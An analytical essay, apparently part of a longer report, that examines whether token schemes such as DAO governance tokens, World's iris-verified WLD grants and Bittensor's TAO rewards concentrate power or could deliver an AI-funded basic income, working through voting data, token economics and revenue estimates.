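The largest sample comes from Cong and colleagues. They began with 342 DAOs on Snapshot and kept the proposals that drew the most votes in each, which left 2,988 proposals in 216 DAOs from 2020 to 2024. In an average vote the top tenth of voters had 76.2 percent of the voting power and the largest voter alone had 37.5 percent. Voters with more than 5 percent of the votes cast had 75.7 percent between them. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 76.2 for this group.)

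Cong and colleagues conclude that DAOs are more centralized than listed companies, where owners of at least 5 percent of the stock together hold 39 percent of it and the largest owner holds 26 percent. But the company figures are shares of all stock, while the DAO figures are shares of the votes cast. If 75 percent of a company's shares vote, and the large owners always do, those owners cast 52 percent of the votes and the largest owner casts 35 percent, close to the largest voter's 37.5 percent in DAOs. A dominant voter in a DAO needs to own much less, however. At a turnout of 6.3 percent, 37.5 percent of the votes cast is only about 2.4 percent of the tokens, roughly a tenth of the largest shareholder's stake in a company. A DAO's dominant voter therefore has much less to lose from a bad decision.

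Bena also questions the comparison because DAO members can see earlier votes before casting their own, while shareholders vote simultaneously.

The large voters are mostly founders and employees, investment firms, paid service providers and well-known community members. At Compound the largest is Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm whose crypto arm Dixon leads. It has more than twice the votes of the second-largest voter, Compound's chief technology officer. Cong and colleagues write that the firm also holds enough UNI to sway Uniswap votes by itself.

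One defense of this arrangement is that large voters rarely overrule small ones. Fritsch and colleagues compared the delegates who together held 90 percent of the votes with all the others. The two groups disagreed on 6 of 84 proposals at Compound and on one at Uniswap. In the Uniswap vote, 50.5 percent of the large delegates' votes were in favor, compared with 34.5 percent of the small delegates' votes. The two groups' interests may mostly agree, but small voters may also follow large ones. In *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), DAO members said they often voted alike because of whales (large token holders), trust in prominent members, and peer pressure.

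Small holders can also lose money even when they aren't outvoted. Cong and colleagues found that the people who manage a DAO's proposals, most of them probably from the core team, bought more tokens before they published proposals that would raise the price. Their market-adjusted return was 9.5 percent higher than if they had traded shortly after publication. The people who sold to them presumably didn't know the proposals were coming.

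### What the numbers leave out

An address can belong to an exchange, a treasury or a contract whose tokens nobody can vote with. At the time of the 2023 study, one contract held about 61 percent of all ENS tokens and was due to release them over several years. Feichtinger and colleagues excluded such addresses and found that it took 94 holders to reach a majority of the remaining tokens. If they had included that contract, it would have held a majority by itself. The table shows that the number of ENS delegates needed for a majority fell from 19 to 1 by 2025. Messias and Ide don't explain the fall, but a single address of this kind may have caused it.

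Large holders also spread tokens over many addresses, sometimes for innocent reasons. For example, an address can have only one delegate, so a firm that wants several delegates has to split its tokens among several addresses. Fritsch and colleagues tried to identify addresses with the same owner by linking those that had sent tokens to each other, but they had to guess which transfers were between accounts of the same owner.

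The Gini coefficient can also understate concentration in small groups. Strike, another of the 21 DAOs, had the second-lowest Gini among delegates, 0.667, although one delegate had a majority. Strike had just four delegates, and with four people the coefficient can't go above 0.75 even if one of them has everything.

People without tokens are missing from all these figures. If m people who own nothing join n holders whose Gini coefficient is G, the new coefficient is

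G′ = (n × G + m) ÷ (n + m)

Adding one person with no tokens for every ENS holder would raise the 2023 Gini coefficient from 0.914 to 0.957. At Uniswap, it would rise only from 0.992 to 0.996. The coefficient is already so close to 1 that leaving out the people the wage argument is about barely changes it.

### Voting-bloc entropy

Fábrega and colleagues designed a measure for another gap. Ten holders at ten addresses look independent, but if they always want the same thing, they act as one large holder. Voting-bloc entropy therefore sorts holders into blocs with similar interests, adds up each bloc's tokens, and measures how evenly the tokens are spread over the blocs. In its simplest version, called min-entropy, only the largest bloc counts:

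entropy = −log₂(largest bloc's share of the tokens)

The entropy is 0 if one bloc has all the tokens, 1 if the largest bloc has half, and 2 if it has a quarter. In the invented network from the introduction, whose ten holders have between 10 and 400 of 1,000 tokens, the entropy is 1.32 if everyone has different interests, because the largest holder has 40 percent. If the two largest holders always agree, their bloc has 60 percent and the entropy falls to 0.74. Splitting the 400 tokens over 40 addresses, which made the Gini coefficient look better, doesn't change the entropy because the addresses have the same interests.

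People who don't care about the votes also form a bloc, which Fábrega and colleagues call the inactivity whale. If the nine smaller holders in the invented network never vote, their 600 tokens are the largest bloc and the entropy is again 0.74. If they then delegate 300 tokens to each of two people with different views, the largest bloc falls back to 40 percent and the entropy rises to 1.32. Delegation spreads power in this case, but if all nine chose the same delegate, the entropy would stay at 0.74.

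Nobody can observe interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate them from voting records. They take ten proposals at a time and use a standard clustering method to sort voters into three groups by how they voted or abstained. Averaged over time, Optimism scored 0.99, Uniswap 0.74 and Aave 0.54. A largest bloc holding about 50, 60 and 69 percent of the tokens, respectively, would give these scores. Uniswap looks more decentralized than Optimism by the Nakamoto coefficient (28 against 20) but less decentralized by this measure. Fábrega and colleagues caution against using this measure to compare DAOs directly.

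Researchers tested a measure of voting blocs on Uniswap's two rounds of voting. The first round, the temperature check, is meant to produce agreement, so blocs should be larger in the final round. The score, which falls as blocs grow, dropped from 0.78 to 0.66. A measure based on token balances would have shown no change.

The test also exposes the main weakness of voting-bloc entropy, which can't distinguish agreement from domination. Voters persuaded by discussion leave the same record as voters afraid to oppose a large holder, so the UNIfication result, 125 million votes to 742, would look extremely centralized in either case. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving popular proposals less weight. This helps with uncontroversial proposals such as security fixes, but someone has to decide which proposals are uncontroversial.

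### Attempts to spread the votes

Delegation is the most common remedy for low turnout, but the evidence on it is mixed. ENS required people to choose a delegate when they claimed their airdrop. As a result, about 60 percent of ENS holders voted in an average decision, either directly or through a delegate, though many of the delegates chosen this way never voted. At Uniswap, which has no such rule, 92 percent of delegations in the 2025 data are addresses delegating to themselves. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, a study of 48 DAOs, concludes that delegation and staking systematically reinforce concentration. This is compatible with the result from Fábrega and colleagues, because delegation helps only as long as no delegate becomes larger than the inactive bloc.

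Part of the trouble is how people find a delegate. Tally, a website that several large DAOs use, lets visitors sort delegates by voting power, which sends new votes to those who already have the most. Messias and Ide propose matching people to delegates by interests, much as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat quiz matches voters to parties. They used language models to infer the priorities of the people behind 391 addresses from their posts on DAO forums, and found that these people's delegations often did not fit the priorities they had expressed. But they haven't tried the matching on real votes, and people who post on governance forums are unusually engaged.

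A DAO could also cap the votes of any one address, or use quadratic voting, in which a holder of n tokens gets √n votes. In the invented network, the largest holder's 400 tokens would bring 20 votes, or 23 percent of the total instead of 40. But if that holder spread the tokens over 40 addresses with 10 each, each address would have 3.16 votes, and the holder would have 65 percent of the total. A holder could evade a cap in the same way. But Cong and colleagues found that insiders profited less where voting rules limited large holders' power, so such rules may help while holders don't evade them. Only 1.2 percent of the proposals in their sample used quadratic voting.

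Both rules need a way to tell people apart, and a DAO that has one can instead give each person one vote, as cooperatives do. Sharma and colleagues compared ten DAOs and found that votes became more concentrated over time in Compound, BitDAO and BanklessDAO, where voting power depends on tokens held, and less concentrated in Proof of Humanity, a registry of verified people who each get one vote. Proof of Humanity is only one case, and its members joined because they wanted such a registry, so it doesn't show what would happen if a network like Uniswap switched. Uniswap's large holders would also have to vote for the change.

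Optimism has given more than $100 million to projects that benefit its network, using voters it picks through personal recommendations. It agreed to an experiment with Fábrega and colleagues that would compare 100 voters chosen this way with 100 people drawn at random from the Optimism community, to see which group votes more independently. The result was still pending when their paper appeared.

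### Who gets Uniswap's fees

UNIfication ended a dispute over trading fees that Squiffs, in *Uniswap Passes 'UNIfication' Fee Switch Proposal*, calls a "multi-year saga". ForkLog (2025) reports that these fees had until then gone entirely to liquidity providers, the people who supply the tokens that others trade against. Uniswap Labs charged its own fees on the website many people use to reach the exchange, and UNI holders received nothing. Holders could vote to take a share of the trading fees, but this "fee switch" stayed off until the vote in December 2025.

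Under the new rules, part of the fees goes to buying UNI and destroying ("burning") it, and Labs gives up its website fees. As with a share buyback, holders receive no payment, but each remaining token becomes a slightly larger share of the total. Uniswap also burned 100 million UNI from its treasury to make up for the burns that would have happened if the fee had been on earlier, according to Whale Alert's *Uniswap UNIfication vote shows overwhelming support* (2025). Those tokens were worth about $590 million, but no holder received any of it.

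Holders therefore have a stronger claim than before, though still an indirect one. Part of what they gained went to Labs, which gets a growth budget of 20 million UNI a year. If Labs spends all of it, the number of UNI in circulation will shrink only if fees destroy more than 20 million a year. At $5.92, the price after the vote, that would take $118 million a year, about a fifth of the roughly $600 million in annual fees that Whale Alert's *Uniswap Passes 'UNIfication' Fee Switch Proposal* (2025) estimates traders pay. By early December 2026 UNI had fallen to $3.78, so any gain from the burn is hard to see in the price.

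The claim also depends on the voters, because large holders could reduce the protocol's share in a later vote, just as they introduced it in this one. Liquidity providers, who lose part of their fees, could vote only if they also owned UNI.

Even a generous fee would bring a typical airdrop recipient very little. If a sixth of the fees, $100 million a year, went to burning UNI, and Labs's budget didn't cancel the effect, the original grant of 400 UNI would gain about $44 a year in value, based on the 900 million UNI left after the treasury burn. If all the fees went to burning, the grant would gain $267, but Uniswap would have nothing left to pay the liquidity providers it depends on. The household in the earlier example, which needs $6,000 a year, would have to sell UNI to collect the $44.

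## World: a token grant for every verified person

World identifies people by their eyes so that it can give tokens to each person instead of each blockchain address, since one person can open thousands of addresses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, started the project with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania. It launched in July 2023 as Worldcoin, and its token is still called WLD. The founders said at the time that it might eventually show a path to a basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) funded by AI.

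Two organizations run the project. Tools for Humanity, a company that Blania leads, builds the hardware and software. World Foundation, a nonprofit, looks after the network's rules and its store of tokens.

### From iris scan to grant

To join, a person visits an Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs the face and both irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If nothing matches, the person receives a World ID, which stays on their phone. When an app later checks whether a user is human, the phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid World ID without revealing whose it is. Nusca (2026) reports in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that the cryptography avoids a central database of individuals and that the company can't read the encrypted identities.

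Checking that someone is unique is much harder than unlocking a phone, which compares a face with one stored face. If two different people's scans match by accident with probability f, and N people have enrolled, the chance of wrongly turning away a newcomer is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If the chance f that scans of two different people match were one in a million, almost every newcomer to a network of 18 million people would match somebody and be wrongly refused. To keep wrong refusals to 1 percent in a network of a billion, f has to be about one in 100 billion. World scans irises because they differ from person to person far more than faces do.

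Verified people collect their WLD in an app. Blockworks' *World’s killer consumer app might be UBI* describes the grants as a year-long program that is also open to people who submit a passport or another government document instead of visiting an Orb. The grants are closer to a basic income than an airdrop is, but they don't qualify as one because they stop after a year.

By July 2026, more than 39 million people had joined World and more than 18 million had visited an Orb, according to World Foundation (2026). World has reached about 1.8 percent of its goal of a billion verified users.

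### Who gets the ten billion tokens

CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023) reported on launch day that World had capped the supply at ten billion WLD for 15 years. World set aside 75 percent for the "community", 13.5 percent for investors in Tools for Humanity, 9.8 percent for the initial development team and 1.7 percent for a reserve. The last three shares total 25 percent, up from the 20 percent that an earlier plan gave insiders. The increase equals 500 million tokens, nearly as many as the 595 million that 12 million people had received in grants by one 2025 count.

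The community's share also limits what verified people can get. World Foundation pays Orb operators, software developers and business partners in WLD too. Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol* reports that the foundation sent Tools for Humanity 93.7 million WLD in one batch for reaching milestones in 2025. That equals what 1.9 million average grant recipients had received.

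At most 143 million WLD, 1.4 percent of the total, could circulate at launch. Early users were due 43 million, and the other 100 million went on three-month loans to market makers, which are trading firms that stand ready to buy and sell a token so others can trade it. On the first day WLD traded at about $2.76, according to Fortune (2023), which put the value of all the circulating tokens at $296 million. At that price the full ten billion would have been worth $27.6 billion, but the price only had to balance demand against the small share in circulation. Critics told DL News that the arrangement would benefit market makers at the expense of small investors. Someone who bought at $2.76 and held until October 24, 2026 lost 83 percent.

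World then released new tokens every day. By April 10, 2026, it had unlocked 4.9 billion WLD, and 3.3 billion were circulating, 23 times the maximum at launch. According to Blockport's *Worldcoin to Cut Daily WLD Unlocks 43% on July 24* (2026), the community's daily release fell that day from 3.2 million tokens to 1.6 million, and that of the team and investors from 1.9 million to 1.3 million. BeInCrypto (2026) quotes the project's explanation that most team and investor tokens came under longer lockups in 2024, to be released daily rather than in sudden large amounts.

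A slower release helps people who already hold WLD, because fewer new tokens reach the market, but it hurts people still waiting for grants. The community's daily release fell by half and the insiders' by about a third, so insiders now receive 45 percent of each day's new tokens, up from 37 percent.

### What one person has received

The 595 million WLD in the 2025 count average just under 50 per recipient. The value of that amount depends almost entirely on the date.

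| How the average grant is valued | Price of WLD | Value |
|---|---|---|
| On the dates people received the tokens | $2.71 (average) | $134 |
| At the time of the count | about $1 | $50 |
| March 2026 | $0.27 | $13 |
| July 24, 2026 | $0.37 | $18 |
| October 20, 2026 | $0.59 | $29 |
| October 24, 2026 | $0.47 | $23 |

The two October prices come from EconoTimes' *Worldcoin (WLD) Slides 13.44% to $0.4669 in Latest Snapshot* (2026). A household that planned to buy groceries with its WLD would have lost a fifth of that money in those four days.

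On average, recipients did best by selling at once, which earned them $134 each, while those who kept everything had $23 in October 2026. In 2021, before the launch, the journalist Kyle Torpey predicted that people would sell their free tokens immediately, turning the fair distribution into "a game of hot potato". If recipients behaved like those of the airdrops above, a large share of them sold.

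Altman also backed a three-year, $60 million trial of regular cash payments to 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois. A random third received $1,000 a month, and the rest, the comparison group, received $50 a month. In the first year, stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell significantly among those who received $1,000, but these effects faded in the second and third years. The researchers wrote that the money could not solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare or the high cost of living. People who received $1,000 also worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group.

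Each person in the higher-paid group received $36,000 over three years. The $134 from World equals about four days of those payments, and $23 equals about 17 hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair to World because many of its users live in much poorer countries than the United States. For someone earning $5 a day, $134 is nearly four weeks' pay. But it comes only once, and the trial suggests that even much larger payments may not improve people's lives for long.

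A fixed supply also makes the grants smaller as World succeeds in reaching more people. If V is the value of all ten billion tokens and N is the number of people who share the community's 75 percent, then

value per person = 0.75 × V ÷ N

At the October 24 price, V was about $4.7 billion. The community's share comes to $195 each for the 18 million people who have visited an Orb, or $3.50 each for a billion people. Supporters can argue that V would rise as more people joined, because a larger registry is more useful, but V would have to reach $16 trillion to give a billion people $12,000 each, which is one year of the trial's payments. The community would then have no tokens left for a second year.

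After the 15 years, the network may create up to 1.5 percent more tokens a year and decide who gets them. This is the only permanent source of new WLD in the plan. If a billion people shared the full 1.5 percent, each would get tokens worth 7 cents a year at October's price.

### Where the money comes from

As with an airdrop, the cash value of a grant comes from the people who buy the tokens. If everyone who now receives new WLD, including the team and investors, sold it immediately, buyers would have to spend about $1.35 million a day to keep the price at October's level. That is $494 million a year, slightly more than all the funding the project has raised.

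Some of the buyers are professional investors. The Defiant's *World Foundation Completes $65 Million Worldcoin Token Sale* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the foundation sold $65 million of WLD to four private buyers, at an average of $0.2719 per token, to pay for making Orbs. That comes to about 239 million tokens. In July, investors led by Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, bought another $52.5 million worth, which they can't sell for a year, according to The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* (2026). An earlier sale in May 2025, which Fintech News Singapore (2026) says Andreessen Horowitz and Bain Capital backed, raised $135 million. The three sales raised about $252 million in total. Tools for Humanity has raised another $240 million by selling its own shares.

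These sales fund the project, but they also compete for buyers with grant recipients who want to sell. The foundation's buyers in March paid a tenth of the tokens' average value when people received them as grants. By October 24 those buyers were up 72 percent on paper, while a grant recipient who had kept the tokens was down 83 percent.

The largest publicly known holder is Eightco, a listed company that buys WLD as an investment. Eightco (2026) reports holding about 302 million tokens, 8 percent of those in circulation. At the average grant size, it would take six million recipients to match that holding.

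A basic income needs money from outside sources, not just token buyers, and the foundation plans to raise it by charging fees to the apps that use World ID, not to their users. AI makes this a plausible business because, as it gets harder to tell people from software, banks, dating services and employers have more reason to pay for proof that someone is human. Companies including Tinder, Docusign, Okta and Zoom have begun to integrate World ID. On Zoom, a system compares the Orb's image of a participant's face with a live selfie and the video feed, and puts a badge on the participant's picture if all three match.

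How much companies will pay is still unclear. World ID has produced 475 million proofs of humanity since launch, according to the foundation's July announcement, which doesn't give fee income. If apps had paid ten cents per proof, they would have paid $47.5 million over three years, or $2.64 for each of the 18 million Orb-verified people. Paying each of those people $1,000 a month would cost $216 billion a year, or about $1,360 per proof at the average number of proofs per year so far.

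There are other signs that revenue is a problem. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reports that Tools for Humanity told its staff about layoffs in June 2026 but did not reveal how many of its more than 500 employees would go. The article adds that the company has struggled to show how the Orb can bring in lasting revenue. In October the company began selling its Zoom service to employers, with Bain Capital, Pantera and the fund manager VanEck among the first partners. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, points out that Pantera and Bain's crypto arm had both bought WLD, so their interest is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would pay. No named bank has signed up.

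Even if the fees grow, WLD holders have no right to them. The foundation told buyers in July that their tokens "do not represent investment interest or rights to profits or returns". It says the fees would support the network's operation and growth. A future vote might direct some of the fees to verified people, but the network has no obligation to pay them.

People may assume that a World grant is a small stake in OpenAI because Altman helped start both organizations. Eightco's release encourages this assumption by listing OpenAI's plan for a data center in Georgia alongside its news about WLD. But WLD is not even a share in Tools for Humanity, and its terms give holders no part of what OpenAI or any other AI company earns. World reaches far more people than the other token schemes but has no AI income to give them. For the basic income to be "funded by AI", an AI company, or a government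 that taxes one, would have to supply the money.

### Paying people to be scanned

Several authorities have objected to the token payment. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World's companies to delete the biometric data they had collected there, finding that they had obtained people's consent by offering them WLD. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy commission ordered Tools for Humanity to stop, because the token incentives amounted to "undue influence" and made users' consent invalid. In 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner objected instead to the collection of face and iris images, calling it "unnecessary and excessive". Authorities in Spain, Portugal, Brazil, Indonesia and South Korea have also investigated, restricted or fined the project.

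World can answer Hong Kong's complaint with better technology, such as keeping the images only on the user's phone, as it now does. The Kenyan and Philippine objection is harder to meet because it gets stronger as the grants get larger. If $50 in tokens puts undue pressure on a poor person to give up an iris scan, $1,000 a month would put far more. States avoid this problem by paying people they have already registered for other reasons. World could do the same if people got a World ID to use Zoom or Tinder and received the grant later. But the grant would then go mainly to office workers and dating app users, and reach fewer poor people.

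The grants also create a market in identities. Press reports from May 2023, before the token's launch, described traders in China buying verified accounts from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya for $30 or less. The Orb had worked properly, since each account belonged to a real and unique person. A trader who bought one for $30 and collected the average grant of $134 would have made $104.

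World has since introduced Face Auth, which compares a selfie with the Orb's picture of the account's owner, so a stolen or sold phone is no longer enough. But a seller who stays in touch with the buyer can still take the selfie, which makes the sale something like a rental. The cost of faking a person limits how much any expected airdrop can pay, and here that cost is the price at which a poor person will take selfies for a buyer. With larger grants, traders would have to bid more for each account and more of the money would reach the sellers, but they would still be exchanging a regular income for a lump sum.

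### The case for World

For all this, World is the only large scheme that pays by head and across borders. Uniswap's airdrop required people to have used a crypto exchange, and a state dividend like Alaska's goes only to the state's residents. This matters if AI profits collect in a few countries. A call center worker in Manila who loses a job to an American company's model can't vote for American taxes on that company, and the Philippine government may be unable to tax it effectively. A worldwide list of unique people would let somebody send that worker money without going through either government. (For now, Manila's regulator has closed this particular route.)

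World's list of verified people might be useful even if WLD became worthless. World's app can already receive bank deposits in some countries and convert them to USDC, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. An AI company or a foundation that wanted to pay every verified person could send dollars the same way. This is the best argument for the project, but it supports the registry and the app, not WLD. Recipients would be better off with USDC than with WLD, whose price fell by a fifth in four days.

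World also has a way to give each person one vote, which most DAOs lack. If its 18 million verified people could vote on the treasury this way, neither Eightco nor the early investors could outvote them by holding more tokens. So far the foundation oversees the treasury, and it says it is gradually expanding the community's role in governance. The foundation sold 239 million tokens at 27 cents each in March and sent 93.7 million to Tools for Humanity.

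## Bittensor: tokens paid for running AI models

Bittensor has income from AI, unlike World, but it has far fewer participants. Bittensor's participants run AI models and related services on their own machines, sell some of that work to customers, and earn a token called TAO.

Bittensor launched in 2021. Like Bitcoin, it will never create more than 21 million tokens, called TAO, and it halves the rate at which it creates them as it approaches that limit. Fortune (2025) reported the first halving in December 2025, and the network now creates 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, or 3,600 a day.

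### Subnets, miners and validators

Bittensor consists of 128 subnets, each a separate market for one service, such as answering prompts, generating images or storing data. A subnet's owner sets it up and writes the rules for the work. Miners do the work, and validators send them test tasks and score the results.

New tokens pay for all of this. By default, 41 percent of a subnet's payout goes to miners, 41 percent to validators and 18 percent to the owner. Owners can now change the split, but miners must get at least 33 percent and validators at most 50 percent. People who don't want to run machines can stake their tokens with a validator, which increases the validator's influence and earns them a share of its pay.

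Bittensor's *Emissions*, an official guide, explains the scoring with three validators and three miners. Each validator divides one point among the miners:

| | Miner A | Miner B | Miner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1 (stake 40) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator 2 (stake 35) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator 3 (stake 25) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Consensus score | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The consensus score is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake are willing to give. Only validator 1, with 40 of the 100 staked tokens, gave miner A as much as 0.60. Validators 1 and 2 together have 75 and both gave at least 0.20, so miner A's consensus score is 0.20. The network cuts every higher score down to the consensus, multiplies what remains by each validator's stake, and adds up:

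- A: 40 × 0.20 + 35 × 0.20 + 25 × 0.10 = 17.5
- B: 40 × 0.30 + 35 × 0.30 + 25 × 0.20 = 27.5
- C: 40 × 0.10 + 35 × 0.30 + 25 × 0.30 = 22

The total is 67, so A gets 26.1 percent of the miners' pool, B gets 41.0 and C gets 32.8. A typical round lasts 72 minutes and has 147.6 tokens for miners, so A, B and C get about 39, 61 and 48 tokens. Without the cut, validator 1's high score for A would have raised A's share to 33.5 percent.

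Validators earn according to their stake and how many of their points remain after the cut. Validator 1 keeps 0.6 of a point, validator 2 keeps 0.8 and validator 3 keeps 0.6. Multiplying these by their percentage stakes of 40, 35 and 25 gives 24, 28 and 15. If the scores stay the same for long enough, validator 1 ends up with 36 percent of the validators' pay and validator 2 with 42 percent, even though validator 1 has the larger stake.

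This punishes a validator who favors a friend, but only while no validator has a majority of the stake. If validator 1 had 55 percent, its scores would become the consensus. It could then give its whole point to one miner, possibly its own machine, and that miner would collect the entire pool.

### Who had the stake and who got the rewards

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined how likely such a takeover was, using 6.66 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025. The records covered 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets that existed at the time. In the median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake and took about 24 percent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of the wallets together held a majority of the stake.

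These percentages overstate the concentration. A subnet usually has 256 places at a time, but the largest in the study had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, most of which must have belonged to participants who came and went. Validators are the ones who need stake, and a typical subnet has room for 64 of them, fewer than the 100 wallets that make up 1 percent of 10,000. The records cover only miners and validators, so a validator's figure probably includes tokens that other people staked with it. Kraken, a crypto exchange, runs one of the largest validators, and many of that validator's tokens presumably belong to customers.

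Another of Lui and Sun's measures is less sensitive to idle wallets. The Herfindahl index squares each holder's share of the stake and adds the results, so ten equal holders score 0.1 and a single holder scores 1. The median subnet scored 0.089, as if about 11 equal holders had all the stake. Stake was less concentrated in subnets with more wallets (correlation −0.67) and in older subnets (−0.59), though the index stopped falling at about 0.08 after six months. So a handful of validators could outvote everyone else even in a mature subnet.

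Lui and Sun also compared rewards with stake and with measured performance. Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95, as expected, because the payout formula multiplies by stake. Among miners, reward had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with stake and 0.10 to 0.30 with performance. Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth more than good work.

This conclusion is weak for miners. The formula above doesn't include a miner's own stake, and successful miners often stake the tokens they earn, so high rewards may produce high stakes. Lui and Sun also used a poor measure of performance, a score called trust, which is the share of a miner's rating that remains after the cut. Trust measures how far validators agree about a miner rather than how good the miner is. If every validator gives a bad miner 0.05, that miner has perfect trust but earns very little.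 Bittensor has since stopped calculating trust.

Both researchers work at FLock.io, another company that uses a blockchain to train AI models. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024), lists FLock.io next to Bittensor. But the raw records are public, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

### A market in subnet tokens

Lui and Sun's data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new TAO among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators set the split. Since February 13, 2025, each subnet has had its own token, and the market for those tokens has determined the split.

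Each subnet has a pool that holds TAO and subnet tokens. In the simplest case, the price of a subnet token is the amount of TAO divided by the amount of subnet tokens, and every trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged. Suppose a pool has 1,000 TAO and 20,000 subnet tokens, so a token costs 0.05 TAO. Someone who puts in 100 TAO receives about 1,818 tokens, which leaves 1,100 TAO and 18,182 tokens in the pool and keeps the product at about 20 million. The price rises 21 percent to 0.0605 TAO. A subnet with a higher token price receives more of the new TAO, which goes into its pool. Its miners, validators and owner earn subnet tokens, which they can sell to the pool for TAO.

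Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, valued all TAO at $3.4 billion in March 2026, or about $345 per token, and the 128 subnet tokens at a combined $1.4 billion. Maymin also sorted the subnet tokens by size each day for 13 months. Measured in TAO, the smallest third returned an average of 1.01 percentage points a day more than the largest third.

Maymin's explanation is that the same purchase raises the price more in a small pool than in a large one. If participants spend d TAO of new rewards on a token whose pool has T TAO, the price rises by about 2d/T, so 1 TAO adds 2 percent in a pool of 100 and 0.02 percent in a pool of 10,000. If so, the gains would come from newly created tokens rather than from customers. Consistent with this, the daily gap fell from 1.17 points to 0.51, close to half, after the December halving. But the network normally adds new TAO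 to a pool together with a matching amount of subnet tokens, which leaves the price unchanged, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

Few people could have collected these gains. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, calculates that trading costs would cancel the whole profit for an investor with $100,000, and that the strategy works only below about $10,000. A small investor would also have had to rebalance the portfolio every day, and the largest third of the tokens lost value.

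*State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) is the best source on ownership since the redesign. Gaspar works for the crypto trading firm FalconX and owns SubnetStats, the company that supplied much of the data. He says he would benefit from more interest in Bittensor, but the figures he reports are unfavorable. By May 2026, holders had staked only 21.3 percent of TAO in individual subnets and 49.6 percent in a general pool called root, which spreads the risk over all subnets. In over a third of subnets, the top 20 holders accounted for most of a week's trading, and only nine subnets had more than 1,000 traders. These figures describe investors, so they don't show whether rewards are spread more evenly than in Lui and Sun's data.

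The redesign also gave owners a reason not to pay miners. From November 2025 to June 2026, the network divided new TAO among subnets according to how much money was flowing into each, and miners who sold their tokens reduced that flow. In April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 percent of their miners' pay, and only 20 destroyed none. Bittensor's *Emission*, another official guide, says that the network returned to price-based shares in June and now gives less to subnets that withhold miners' pay.

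### What customers pay

Bittensor does have customers. The Block reports that Reading Football Club uses one subnet's software to process match footage. The network's most popular service is Chutes, which runs AI models for subscribers and for companies that pay by use. DefiLlama, a site that tracks blockchain businesses, recorded $3.53 million in revenue for Chutes from January to August 2026, a rate of about $5.3 million a year. In June, DefiLlama did not track fees for any other Bittensor service, so nobody outside the network has a reliable total for the network's revenue.

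The other estimates vary enormously:

| Source | What it counts | Dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| DefiLlama | Customers of Chutes | 5.3 million |
| Gaspar | Fees for registering and making transactions | 17 million |
| Bloomberg | Chutes and two other computing subnets | 20 million |
| BlockEden.xyz | All "AI revenue", from one quarter's figure | 172 million |
| For comparison | New TAO at $200 each (June 2026) | 263 million |
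| For comparison | New TAO at $345 each (March 2026) | 453 million |

Gaspar's $17 million is not AI income, since the people who pay these fees are mostly miners, owners and traders. The $20 million comes from *Bittensor's AI Compute Subnets Collectively Reach $20M ARR*, which the investor Seth Bloomberg wrote before the halving. The highest figure, $43 million for the first quarter of 2026, comes from BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue* (2026). Chutes, the network's most popular service, took in $1.39 million that quarter, so the rest of the network would have had to earn 30 times as much to reach that total. Even if it did, the new TAO issued that quarter was worth about $112 million at the March price, more than two and a half times the claimed revenue. The June price is from BanklessTimes' *Bittensor TAO Price Targets $240 Reclaim as Fundamentals Build* (2026).

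AMBCrypto cites an estimate by the firm Pine Analytics that the Chutes subnet alone receives 518 new TAO a day, worth $52 million a year. That is ten times what its customers pay. Defenders of the network object to such comparisons. TAO Daily's *"The $TAO Bear Case" and the Rebuttal* calls it a mistake to assume that emissions flow directly to participants, and new TAO does go into the pool.

But one can count participants' pay instead. Chutes creates 7,200 of its own tokens a day for its miners, validators and owner. At the late November 2026 price of $10.83, these were worth $28 million a year, still more than five times what customers paid. Gaspar reports that Chutes spends all or most of its revenue on buying back its tokens. At that price, a year's revenue of $5.3 million would buy about 490,000 tokens, compared with the 2.6 million created for participants each year. DefiLlama records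 no revenue passed on to holders, and the token had fallen 90 percent from its 2025 peak.

Existing token holders bear most of the cost, because new tokens shrink their share of the total. By August 2026 the network had issued 11.2 million TAO, and 3,600 more a day adds nearly 12 percent a year. Gaspar gives yields of up to 10 percent for staking in root. A holder who earned the full 10 percent would still end the year with a slightly smaller share, and one who didn't stake would lose about a tenth of their share.

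The household in the earlier example, which is short $6,000 a year, would need $60,000 of TAO to earn that amount at 10 percent. Between March and June 2026, TAO's price fell from about $345 to $200. The household would have lost about $25,000, or roughly four years of the missing pay.

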